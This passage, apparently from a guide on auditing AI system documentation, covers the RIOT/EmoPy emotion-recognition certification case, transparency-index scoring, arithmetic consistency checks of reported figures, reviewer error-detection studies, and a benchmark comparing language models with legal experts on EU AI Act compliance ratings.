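Autischer and colleagues compiled 13 sources on RIOT and EmoPy, including code repositories, articles, software documentation, a TED talk and a promotional video. They also asked EmoPy's lead developer questions, though some details had become less clear over time. They recommend building a central archive of all available material before starting the assessment.

The paper's reference list dates the RIOT repository to 2019 and the EmoPy repository to 2021, but a photograph in the paper shows the installation in New York in 2018. The code may have changed in between. A repository normally keeps its history, so a reviewer can look up the version from the time of the exhibition.

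AI agents can help find public information about AI systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compared what researchers and an agent each found about six AI companies. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 of 100 topics per company and less on eight. The agent was better at finding scattered information about how models are used and monitored, while the researchers did better on training data and computing power, which required reading a few documents in depth. The agent also returned passages that only looked relevant. It ran on Claude 4, a 2025 model, and a current model would probably do better, but someone still has to check that each passage is relevant to the claim.

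### Recording gaps and assumptions

For each gap, the reviewer should record what is missing, who might have it, which claims depend on it and what assumption, if any, fills it. Sometimes the provider doesn't have the information either. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's general-purpose model is entitled under the AI Act only to the information in Annex XII, a subset of the documentation that the model's developer must give the authorities on request. The Act expects the two companies to agree in writing on further information and technical access, so a reviewer can ask to see that agreement.

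The most important information missing from the documents on RIOT was which trained model the installation used and which emotions it predicted. Autischer and colleagues filled these gaps with assumptions, which they tried to keep to a minimum.

| Gap | Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model in RIOT | EmoPy's standard convolutional network (a common type of neural network for images), without changes | The description of the model and every accuracy figure |
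| The emotions it predicted | Anger, fear, calm and surprise | Which training images and test results are relevant |
| Documentation written for certification | Articles and videos can take its place | Almost every answer in the assessment |

The assumption about the model is plausible because EmoPy's developers found that the convolutional network performed best overall among the several architectures it offers. But Palmer's team could have retrained or modified it for the exhibition. Any finding about accuracy therefore depends on this assumption, which belongs next to the finding because readers of the conclusion may not see the list of assumptions.

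### Assessing EmoPy with the Fraunhofer catalogue

Autischer and colleagues used the assessment catalogue by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues. The English version, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), appeared 18 months after the German original. On its *AI Assessment Catalog* page, Fraunhofer IAIS recommends the catalogue to developers as a guide to building trustworthy applications, and to auditors examining them.

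The assessor first writes a profile of the system and describes its life cycle, from planning to operation. The assessor then carries out a protection requirements analysis, rating the possible harm in six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In each dimension that matters, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and criteria for meeting them, examines the provider's measures and reaches an overall judgement. The last steps are to look for conflicts between dimensions and decide on certification.

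Autischer and colleagues rated the use of EmoPy in RIOT, an art installation, as low risk for transparency and safety and medium risk for the other four dimensions. A misclassified emotion, for example, could degrade a visitor's experience but would cause no major harm. These ratings depend on the setting. The AI Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, so a medium rating in the catalogue doesn't indicate a system's legal class.

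They then examined only two of the four medium-risk dimensions, reliability and fairness, to limit the work. Even good results on both would not have been enough to certify the system.

The main evidence on EmoPy's reliability was its developers' own test results. They had published a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes one emotion for another, for each of two datasets of facial expressions. Autischer and colleagues combined the two matrices, accounting for one dataset being about 100 times smaller than the other. They judged that the system performs well enough for its limited task, but they found gaps in its documentation and no tests of robustness. They concluded that it is certifiable with improvements in both areas.

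On fairness, they found too little analysis of possible bias, no clear metrics and no definition of the groups to compare. They judged the system "not certifiable without significant further improvements".

The fairness verdict sounds harsher than the finding that the system performs well enough, but it has a firmer basis because it concerns gaps in the documents themselves. It is not evidence that EmoPy is biased, since a model that nobody has checked for bias may still treat people equally. The performance finding is about behaviour, and it relies on the developers' tests and on the assumption that RIOT used the standard model. Anyone can recalculate the published figures, but new evidence of behaviour came only with the rebuilt version described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

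In an ordinary certification, the assessor reports a gap, the developers write the missing document or change the system, and the assessor checks again. EmoPy's team was no longer working on it, so nobody could run the robustness tests or choose fairness metrics. Autischer and colleagues explain that this left two possible outcomes, certifiable or not certifiable with the available materials. "Certifiable with improvements" amounted to a refusal because no one was going to make the improvements.

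A certification body has to decide one way or the other, but a reviewer who only reports findings can be more precise. Without any robustness tests, the documents neither supported nor contradicted the claim that EmoPy was robust, so its robustness was "not determinable from documents". If a project is active, the reviewer should also find out whether the missing evidence exists, because a provider may be able to send an existing test report within a day, while a new study of bias could take months.

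The Fraunhofer catalogue took a lot of time to use. Autischer and colleagues found that some of its questions were nearly identical and that it lacked guidance on how to answer them. They considered a more technical catalogue from the certification company TÜV Austria, but the full version is not public. A third catalogue, by the public audit institutions of five European countries, groups related questions and might be quicker, though it demands more expertise. They found the opening parts of the Fraunhofer catalogue especially useful for understanding a system, so a reviewer with little time could begin with those and choose a shorter list of questions for the rest of the assessment.

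### What completeness scores measure

Some organisations turn the stocktaking into a score. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates the developers of large general-purpose models. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so its score is

*S* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₀₀,

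where each *d* is 1 or 0. The average was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

Most indicators concern whether a company discloses something. IBM, for example, earned a point for publishing its evaluation of risks, in which its model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven categories of harm (higher is better). Much worse results would have earned the same point. A company can even get a point for disclosing that it lacks some information, such as the energy used in training, if it names the party that has it. A few indicators reward practices that may improve safety, such as paying outsiders who find flaws, but none measures how safe the model is. All indicators have equal weight, so a figure for water use counts as much as an evaluation of risks.

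The index measures disclosure fairly consistently. Two independent scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements. The scores also reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise. Seven companies wrote their own reports, often including information that was not yet public. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, which scored about half as much on average. Companies could respond to their initial scores, and final scores averaged almost ten points higher.

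Comparisons over time need similar care. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the selection of companies changed. Some of the decline is real, since OpenAI stopped disclosing who supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

The scores also need checking, because Wan and colleagues give different totals in different places for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make it possible to add up all 13 totals. Only the higher figures for Anthropic and Meta produce the published average.

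The results for single indicators are more useful to a reviewer than the totals, because they show which documents to request. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four published risk evaluation results when they released the model, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, a reviewer cannot tell how much of a high score is due to the model having seen the answers in training.

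## Checking the documents for errors and contradictions

A reviewer can find some errors with only a calculator, because many published figures constrain one another. For example, the parameter counts of a model's layers must add up to its stated size, and a percentage of test cases must correspond to a whole number of cases. The reviewer can then compare the documents with each other and with outside sources.

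EmoPy is documented in two papers on its certification, its developers' own account and its source code. The recalculations below use only figures published in these sources, but do not appear in them. Most of the mismatches have harmless explanations and none proves a defect, but each is worth raising with the people who built or tested the system.

### The size and shape of the network

Autischer and colleagues list the network's layers in a table, with each layer's output size and parameter count. They give the total as 15,640 parameters, but the column adds up to 15,644. The difference has no practical importance, and may come from rounding to the nearest ten or from leaving out the four constants in the last layer, one for each emotion.

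The output sizes may contain a more serious error. A convolutional layer passes small filters over an image, and each filter produces its own map, called a channel. After the second layer, the data form a block 58 pixels high, 58 pixels wide and 10 channels deep. A pooling layer then normally shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square, which would give 29×29×10. The table instead gives 58×29×5, which halves the width and the number of channels but leaves the height unchanged.

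A misprint seems unlikely, because the parameter counts show the same thing. A convolutional layer with *F* filters of *k*×*k* pixels, working on *c* channels, has

(*k*² × *c* + 1) × *F*

parameters. The third convolutional layer has ten 4×4 filters and 810 parameters, so 16*c* + 1 = 81 and *c* = 5. It must have received five channels. The table below compares the published network with one whose pooling layers halve both image dimensions.

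| Layer | Published output | Published parameters | Output with usual pooling | Parameters with usual pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 61×61×10 | 170 | 61×61×10 | 170 |
| Convolution 2 | 58×58×10 | 1,610 | 58×58×10 | 1,610 |
| Pooling 1 | 58×29×5 | 0 | 29×29×10 | 0 |
| Convolution 3 | 55×26×10 | 810 | 26×26×10 | 1,610 |
| Convolution 4 | 52×23×10 | 1,610 | 23×23×10 | 1,610 |
| Pooling 2 | 52×11×5 | 0 | 11×11×10 | 0 |
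| Flattening | 2,860 | 0 | 1,210 | 0 |
| Output | 4 | 11,444 | 4 | 4,844 |
| Total | | 15,644 | | 9,844 |

The code suggests a cause. Software can store an image's channels before or after its height and width. In EmoPy's *Source code for neuralnets*, the convolutional layers specify that channels come last, but the pooling layers specify no order. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, the library underneath EmoPy, a layer with no specified order uses the one in a settings file on the user's computer, which is channels last unless someone has changed it. If the developers' file said that channels come first, the pooling layers would have read 58×58×10 as 58 channels of 58×10 pixels and halved the last two numbers, giving the 58×29×5 in the table.

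If this explanation is right, the same code builds a network with 15,644 parameters on one computer and 9,844 on another. The code's version number would then not be enough to identify the model, so the reviewer should ask for the layer summary of the trained model that the installation used. The unusual pooling may have done no harm, since the network learned its weights with it. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the usual kind would have worked better.

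*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes its baseline model, a rebuilt version of EmoPy, as functionally equivalent to the original, though perhaps not identical in every edge case. It reports approximately 1,700 parameters for this model, about a ninth of the published total for EmoPy. That count also seems too low for the design described, which has two convolutional blocks with ten 4×4 filters each. Even with one layer per block and greyscale images, the two layers would have 170 + 1,610 = 1,780 parameters, before counting the final layer.

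The figure may be a different quantity reported by mistake. For example, the final layer would receive 1,690 values if the images were 64×64 pixels and pooling followed each of the two layers. The rebuild's code is public, so a reviewer can read it to find out. The rebuild otherwise follows EmoPy closely, and its training error measure, optimisation method and rule for stopping early all match EmoPy's code.

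That code also shows that the final layer uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The notes in the code describe the outputs as probabilities, but nothing in this layer makes them add up to 1. The reviewer should ask whether a later step converts them, particularly as the rebuild has the same final layer and later tests found very low confidence in its predictions.

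### Whether the parts fit the whole

The baseline rebuild's accuracy on its validation set, the images its makers held back from training, was 51.29% for FER2013 and 60.80% for Cohn-Kanade. FER2013 is a large collection of faces, mostly from the web, and Cohn-Kanade consists of short sequences in which volunteers act out expressions. The combined accuracy was 53.88%. If this is an average over all the images, the share *w* that came from Cohn-Kanade satisfies

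53.88 = (1 − *w*) × 51.29 + *w* × 60.80,

so *w* = 2.59 / 9.51, or about 27%. Rounding in the published figures could move this by only a fraction of a percentage point.

For the same four emotions, however, the earlier paper lists 153 images from Cohn-Kanade and 20,274 from FER2013. Cohn-Kanade's share is then under 1%, which would give a combined accuracy of about 51.4%. There are several innocent explanations:

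- The team may have taken several still images from each Cohn-Kanade sequence.
- Every sequence starts with a neutral face, which could serve as a "calm" image. The earlier paper lists no calm images from Cohn-Kanade.
- The validation set may have a larger share of Cohn-Kanade than the training set, or contain altered copies of its images.
- The team may have used FER+, a newly labelled version of FER2013, which would change the number of images for each emotion.
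- The combined figure may be another kind of average, such as the mean over batches of images.
- One of the three percentages may be a typing error.

Other totals narrow the possibilities a little. The validation set has 3,620 images, and 27% of them is about 986. The whole baseline dataset has 20,940 images, only 666 more than the number of FER2013 images in the earlier table, so extra Cohn-Kanade stills cannot explain the weight on their own unless the number of FER2013 images also fell. The training and validation sets together contain 20,582 images. The other 358 may be a small test set.

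The results also differ from those of the original developers. *EmoPy*, an article by the project's lead at Thoughtworks, the technology consultancy that created the toolkit, reports that the network reached a validation accuracy of 56.37% on these four emotions and did worse on Cohn-Kanade than on FER2013. The rebuild did better on Cohn-Kanade, plausibly because its makers trained on both datasets, while the original developers used only FER2013. Posed, frontal faces may be easier to classify for a model that has already been trained on some.

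The gap in accuracy is harder to dismiss. The rebuild scored five percentage points lower than the developers' figure, which appears to come from the 15% of FER2013 that they held back, about 3,040 images of these emotions. The rebuild was tested on images from the same collection, and with samples of this size, the random choice of images would usually account for a difference of less than three points. Training the same network twice can also give different results, so the rebuild could still be faithful. But a reviewer should ask why it scored lower before applying its test results to the original.

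Most of the rebuild's other figures pass these checks. The enhanced model's accuracy is 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, which matches the reported gap of 3.56 points. Its dataset grew from 23,630 original images to 259,930, exactly 11 times as many, which is consistent with adding ten altered copies of each image to the originals. Reviewers should record successful checks too, so that readers can see how much of the document the reviewers covered.

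### Working out a sample size from a percentage

The enhanced model's accuracy for people over 70 was 45.61%. The text does not give the number of images in this group, but it must be at least 57. The number of correct answers has to be a whole number, and 57 is the smallest total that can produce this percentage, with 26 correct. With 46 images, for instance, 21 correct answers give 45.65% and 20 give 43.48%.

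Assuming ordinary rounding and a simple count of correct answers, the only numbers below 239 that fit are 57 and its multiples (114, 171 and 228). The true number could therefore be larger than 57, but this minimum is useful for working out how uncertain the result could be.

Suppose the model's true accuracy for this group is *p*, and the *n* images are independent of one another. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Its variance is *np*(1 − *p*), so the share of correct answers has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For samples that are not too small, about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Using the observed accuracy in place of *p* gives

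1.96 × √(0.4561 × 0.5439 / 57) ≈ 0.129.

The 95% interval is therefore 45.6% ± 12.9 percentage points, or roughly 33% to 59%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 33% to 58%. The margin would be about 9 points with 114 images and about 6.5 points with 228.

Even with only 57 images, the smallest possible number, the whole interval would lie below 60%, the minimum that the rebuild's makers set for overall accuracy. That would be enough images to show that the model does worse for older people, but too few to show how much worse. The interval would be too narrow if the images included several of the same person or altered copies of one photograph. It also describes people whom software classed as over 70, because the makers had no record of ages for the baseline data and used the FairFace library to estimate them from the faces.

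### The GRIM test and its relatives

The GRIM test from psychology, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, the mean must be a multiple of 1/20. A reported mean of 3.47 is impossible, because the answers would have to add up to 69.4. *The GRIM Test* applied the check to 260 recent articles in leading journals. Only 71 had suitable data, and 36 of those contained at least one mean that appeared inconsistent with the sample size.

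Accuracy is also a mean of whole numbers, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline rebuild's 53.88% fails the test if it is a simple share of the 3,620 validation images, because 1,950 correct answers would give 53.87% and 1,951 would give 53.90%. Averaging over batches of unequal size could produce 53.88%, so the figure may be sound even though its description is incomplete.

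The test loses power as samples grow. With 3,620 images, about 36% of percentages with two decimal places are possible, so a random wrong figure would pass about a third of the time. With 10,000 images or more, every such percentage is possible, so the test cannot detect any errors. The test also requires knowing the correct sample size and how the developers rounded.

Several scores from the same test allow a stricter check than a single score. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, check whether any whole numbers of correct positive and negative answers could produce all the reported scores at once. A program can try every combination, but they also give a faster method for large datasets. Their tests cover 20 common scores.

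The software for these tests, *mlscorecheck* (2023), comes with an example of 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. A classifier that gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right has a sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.8464. If a paper reported an accuracy of 0.8474, the classifier would need 932.14 correct answers, so the software would report an inconsistency.

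A failed check proves that the reported scores or the assumed experiment must be wrong, but not which, since the reviewer may have misunderstood how the developers ran the test. The checks can still reveal problems across a whole field. When Fazekas and Kovács applied an earlier version to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina, they concluded that most of the studies ranked methods by scores that were not directly comparable, even though the studies used the same test images.

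### What a simple guess would score

An accuracy figure can be calculated correctly and still be misleading. Thoughtworks reports a validation accuracy of 94.04% for telling anger from disgust, but FER2013 has 4,953 images of anger and only 547 of disgust. If the validation images have the same proportions, a program that always answered "anger" would be right about 90% of the time, about four percentage points less than the network.

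The four-emotion result of 56.37% shows more skill, although it sounds worse. Always answering "calm", the most common of the four labels, would score about 31%. When a document gives the number of cases in each group, the reviewer should calculate this baseline and put it next to the reported score. If the numbers are missing, the reviewer should ask for them or for the accuracy on each group.

### Whether the tested version is the one in use

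A test result is evidence about a deployed system only if the testers ran the same version or a close enough one. Readers can partly check what Autischer and colleagues assumed about RIOT against the developers' article. It supports the choice of EmoPy's standard convolutional network, because the developers used that network "exclusively when moving forward with the RIOT project".

The article casts doubt on the assumption that RIOT used four emotions. According to Thoughtworks, the film branches depending on whether the viewer's dominant emotion is fear, anger or calm. The article gives accuracy figures for seven sets of emotions, but not for this one. If RIOT used a three-emotion model, its accuracy is missing from the published results. It may have been higher than 56%, since the developers found that their networks did better with fewer emotions. RIOT could also have used the four-emotion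 model and ignored its output for surprise.

Training is another source of mismatches. Autischer and colleagues note that the model behind their combined confusion matrix was trained only on the original images, whereas the final model was also trained on altered copies. The developers say such copies raised this network's accuracy by about 30 percent, so the matrix may make the final model look worse than it was. The documents also contradict each other about the training data. Autischer and colleagues name both FER2013 and Cohn-Kanade as training data for the matrix, but according to the developers' article, all the article's matrices come from models trained on FER2013.

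Small details can help put undated documents in order. The developers' article mentions four network designs, and the online source code contains four. EmoPy's readme mentions five and calls the fifth the most recent addition. The article and online code therefore probably describe an earlier state of the toolkit than the readme does, so a reviewer should not attribute the fifth network's results to the 2018 installation.

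### Whether the test resembles the intended use

EmoPy's developers designed it for an installation with controlled lighting. Its readme says it works best on evenly lit faces, or on images similar in style and framing to the training data. FER2013 contains web images taken from many angles, in which some expressions seem spontaneous and others exaggerated, while the people in Cohn-Kanade are acting in front of a camera.

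Neither dataset closely matches the installation, and the differences could raise or lower accuracy. Even lighting and a fixed camera should make the task easier, but visitors watching a film may show much weaker expressions than volunteers who are trying to look frightened, which would make it harder. A reviewer can't tell from the published accuracy which effect is larger, so a claim about accuracy in RIOT remains unverified even if every figure in the documents is correct.

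The reviewer can often list the relevant differences by comparing the provider's intended use with the description of the test data. For a face recognition or emotion recognition system, these may include differences in the camera, the lighting, the angle, the people and how they came to make the expression. The provider can then say which of these it has tested. For example, the rebuild's makers tested their enhanced model on darkened images, blurred images and images with simulated head coverings. It fell to 54.89% on blurred images but stayed above 66% on the others. Those tests cover several conditions that might occur with a webcam, though shapes drawn over a face only approximate real headscarves and hats.

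### What the reported results leave out

Reporting standards list what a description of a test should contain. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for developers' reports on AI models. It initially covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but many of its criteria apply to any test. Under the standard, a report should state which version of the model the testers ran, which safeguards were active, how many questions there were, how the testers scored the answers, how uncertain the result is, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM includes a template for developers, and outsiders can use the standard to judge whether a report has enough detail.

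The text of the paper on the enhanced emotion recognition model gives neither the size of the test set nor intervals for its accuracy figures. It gives a minimum accuracy of 60%, which the model exceeded with 68.19%, but a reviewer would want to know when and why the makers chose this threshold. If they chose it after the test, passing it would be little evidence that the model is good enough.

The reported improvement over the baseline, from 53.88% to 68.19% accuracy, also needs more explanation, because the first figure comes from validation images and the second from a test set drawn from a different mix of data. The makers had added a third collection of faces and halved the number of calm images, so some of the improvement may come from easier images. To separate this from improvement in the model, someone would have to run both models on the same set.

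Like a transparency score, a standard of this kind measures only the report. It helps a reviewer mainly by exposing omissions that no calculation would reveal. A reviewer who knows the sample size can easily estimate a missing interval, but can't work out from an accuracy figure how many times the developers ran the test before reporting it.

### When consistent documents are false

All these checks compare statements with arithmetic or with other statements, so false documents can pass them. If the rebuild's makers had wanted to hide the model's weakness with older faces, they could have reported 70.18% instead of 45.61%. That figure is 40 out of 57, so it would also pass the granularity check. Scores calculated from an invented table of right and wrong answers would pass *mlscorecheck* too, because the software only checks whether some set of answers could produce them.

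Honest mistakes can be equally hard to see. Fazekas and Kovács describe a series of papers that reported nearly perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. In 11 of them, the results were too good because of data leakage: information from the test cases had reached the model during training. Such a model really does give the right answers in testing, and its developers may count them correctly, so the published figures can be consistent. The rebuild's makers could have introduced a similar fault if they had made the altered copies of each face before dividing the images into training and test sets. A reviewer can ask them which step came first, and can check the answer if the code is available. Other researchers discovered the leakage in the premature birth papers by re-implementing the methods and running them.

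## How often reviewers find the faults in a document

A reviewer can miss a fault or report one that isn't there. To measure how often reviewers miss faults, a researcher can plant known faults in a document and count how many they report. Medical researchers have done this with journal articles. Studies of AI documentation have mostly measured whether reviewers agree with one another, which is easier to establish but less informative.

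### Errors planted in medical papers

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, which they sent to the reviewers over several months. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

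These counts may understate what the reviewers could have found, because some may have stopped looking once they had enough reason to reject a paper. In an earlier BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, reviewers commented on two on average, and none found more than five. One of them later wrote to Times Higher Education that the review had listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the journal wanted one. But stopping early can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the error reviewers detected most often, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

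Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. In the same trial, one group attended a one-day workshop after reviewing the first paper, and another worked through a training package at home (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

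Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. Of the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although on average they had found less than a quarter of its major errors. That may be enough for a certification decision, since one serious fault can justify a refusal. But if the provider corrects only the faults the reviewer listed and applies again, most of the others will probably still be there.

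The 30% figure may not carry over to AI documentation. The untrained BMJ reviewers spent under two hours on a paper on average, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, whereas a paid assessor may have days and can question the provider. But a technical file is usually longer than a journal article and requires knowledge of law, statistics and software. Reviewers can also miss most faults when none have been planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

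Readers also have difficulty noticing when two statements in a document cannot both be true. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) found this in a study of 260 readers, *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*. That is a good reason to do the arithmetic checks one by one instead of hoping to spot a wrong total while reading.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose each reader has a probability *p* of finding a given fault, and the readers work independently. The probability that at least one of *n* readers finds it is

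1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the first BMJ paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, so the chance *p* that one reviewer would find a given error was about 0.287. If reviewers find errors independently, two would together find 1 − 0.713² ≈ 49% of the major errors, or 4.4 of the nine. It would take seven reviewers to find 90%.

This calculation assumes that all faults are equally hard to find, which is unrealistic. If a fault is hard for the first reader, it is usually hard for the second reader too. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability of finding fault *j*. The share that two readers find is then

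1 − (1 − *p̄*)² − Var(*p*ⱼ),

where *p̄* is the average of these probabilities and Var(*p*ⱼ) is their variance. The variance is what shared blind spots cost. As an illustration, suppose readers have a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. One reader still finds 2.58 errors on average, but additional readers add less.

| Readers | Major errors found if all nine are equally hard | Major errors found if three are easy and six hard |
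|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 6.7 |

In this example, the second reader finds 1.4 new errors instead of 1.8. Some faults have a *p*ⱼ of zero because the document contains no trace of them, and adding readers will not uncover those.

Two readers who work separately can also estimate how many faults they have both missed. If one finds six faults, the other finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. They have found eight different faults, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. If the readers share blind spots, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. The method fails if the second reader has seen the first reader's notes.

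Choosing a better reviewer may help as much as adding a second one. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors each reviewer found in the first BMJ paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and all the errors equally hard to find, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the reviewers probably differed in skill or effort. A reviewer one standard deviation above average found about 4.5 errors, as many as two average reviewers working independently would find between them. Part of that lead would be luck and would not carry over to the next paper.

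A second reader with a different background should miss different faults. In two trials covered by the meta-analysis of peer review, adding a statistical reviewer appeared to help. For the technical file of a hiring tool, a lawyer and a statistician would probably make a better pair than two lawyers. The lawyer may not know that a test set is too small, and the statistician may not know that the AI Act requires the provider to set its thresholds before testing.

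### How far legal experts agree about compliance

Some faults in AI documentation are matters of judgement, such as whether a provider has done enough about a known bias. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, measured how far legal experts agree on such questions, and how closely language models match them. Providers rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. It worked in three steps:

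1. It described a system for one of eight uses, such as credit scoring, exam monitoring or traffic safety.
2. It wrote a compliance profile, which specified whether and how the system should violate one of five articles of the AI Act (Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15).
3. It wrote the section of technical documentation that the provider of such a system might submit, without commenting on whether the system complied.

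The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. In the instructions, they asked for subtle, realistic violations and ruled out any that consisted of errors in the documentation itself, such as lies or missing details.

One excerpt concerns SafeRoute, an invented system that predicts traffic hazards. Its profile specified training data that under-represented poorer and suburban areas. The resulting documentation states that these areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and that the system underestimates the risk there. It also describes attempts to correct the bias and says that the user guidance warns about the remaining problem. The fault is easy to find, but it is hard to decide whether the provider's response satisfies Article 10.

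Six experts with legal training (one student, three graduates and two qualified lawyers) rated the excerpts, with three assigned to each. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per excerpt. SafeRoute received a 2 and two 3s. They also rated how plausible the documents were, and the median score was 4 out of 5.

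Marino and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between the raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The experts' alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two raters account for much of the disagreement, one consistently strict and the other lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. On one credit scoring excerpt, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5.

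A provider's result may therefore depend on which expert reads the file. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this effect. Having them all rate a few of the same documents first also reduces it, by showing which experts are strict or lenient. But some of the disagreement comes from the Act itself, since courts have not yet interpreted it and the technical standards are late.

We can't tell from the ratings how many violations the experts missed. About 43% of the scores were 4 or 5, although the researchers had steered only a third of the excerpts towards compliance. The experts may have overlooked violations or judged them acceptable. GPT-4.1 mini may also have failed to write some of them into the text. Marino and colleagues are right not to treat the profiles as correct answers.

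### Language models as readers

Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. They received the system description, the text of the article and nearly the same instructions, but unlike the experts they couldn't look anything up. The table compares six of them with the median of the three expert scores. Weighted kappa is another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. This version penalises a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference.

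| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the experts' median | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest overall, scoring within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. The paper's text also gives it the lowest average error, 0.458 points, but the paper's results give GPT-5 an error of 0.450. The difference equals one point on one of the 120 excerpts.

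The direction of the errors matters more than this ranking, because a score that is too high may let a non-compliant system through, while one that is too low makes some extra work for the provider. When GPT-4o, Grok 3 mini and o3 mini differed from the experts, they were nearly always too lenient. Two models outside the table, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more often too strict. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average overestimate from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa fell to 0.722, so it became stricter without getting better at telling good documents from bad ones. Withholding the text of the Act reduced kappa more, to 0.654.

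The researchers also tested whether a model could replace one of three experts in scoring 60 excerpts. They compared the model's scores and that expert's scores with those of the other two experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. Measured by agreement with other experts, the best models of 2025 could therefore rate these excerpts about as well as an individual expert.

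That standard is weak. The systems do not exist, so nobody could have tested whether SafeRoute underestimates risk in the suburbs. Agreement between a model and a lawyer shows that they read the text the same way, but both would be wrong about the system if the text were false. The benchmark also excludes lies and missing details, which account for many of the faults a reviewer most needs to catch. Each excerpt covers a single article, so the models did not have to compare distant parts of a long file.

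A second model does not provide an independent check either. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed much more closely with each other (0.92) than with the experts, and each overrated the same share of excerpts. Agreement between them therefore mostly reflects a shared tendency to overrate.

Saul-54B, a model trained for legal work, reached a kappa of 0.596, lower than any of the ten general-purpose models. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin and Haszprunar, 2026) reports a similar result from 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the five assistants built for regulatory work consistently outperformed off-the-shelf ones. The questions test knowledge of the Act, which a reviewer needs but which is not enough to make someone good at finding faults in a file.

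### A newer test on real documentation

All ten models in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026) used newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the documentation of real software. It evaluated TERE4AI, an open-source tool that works out what the AI Act requires of a particular system.

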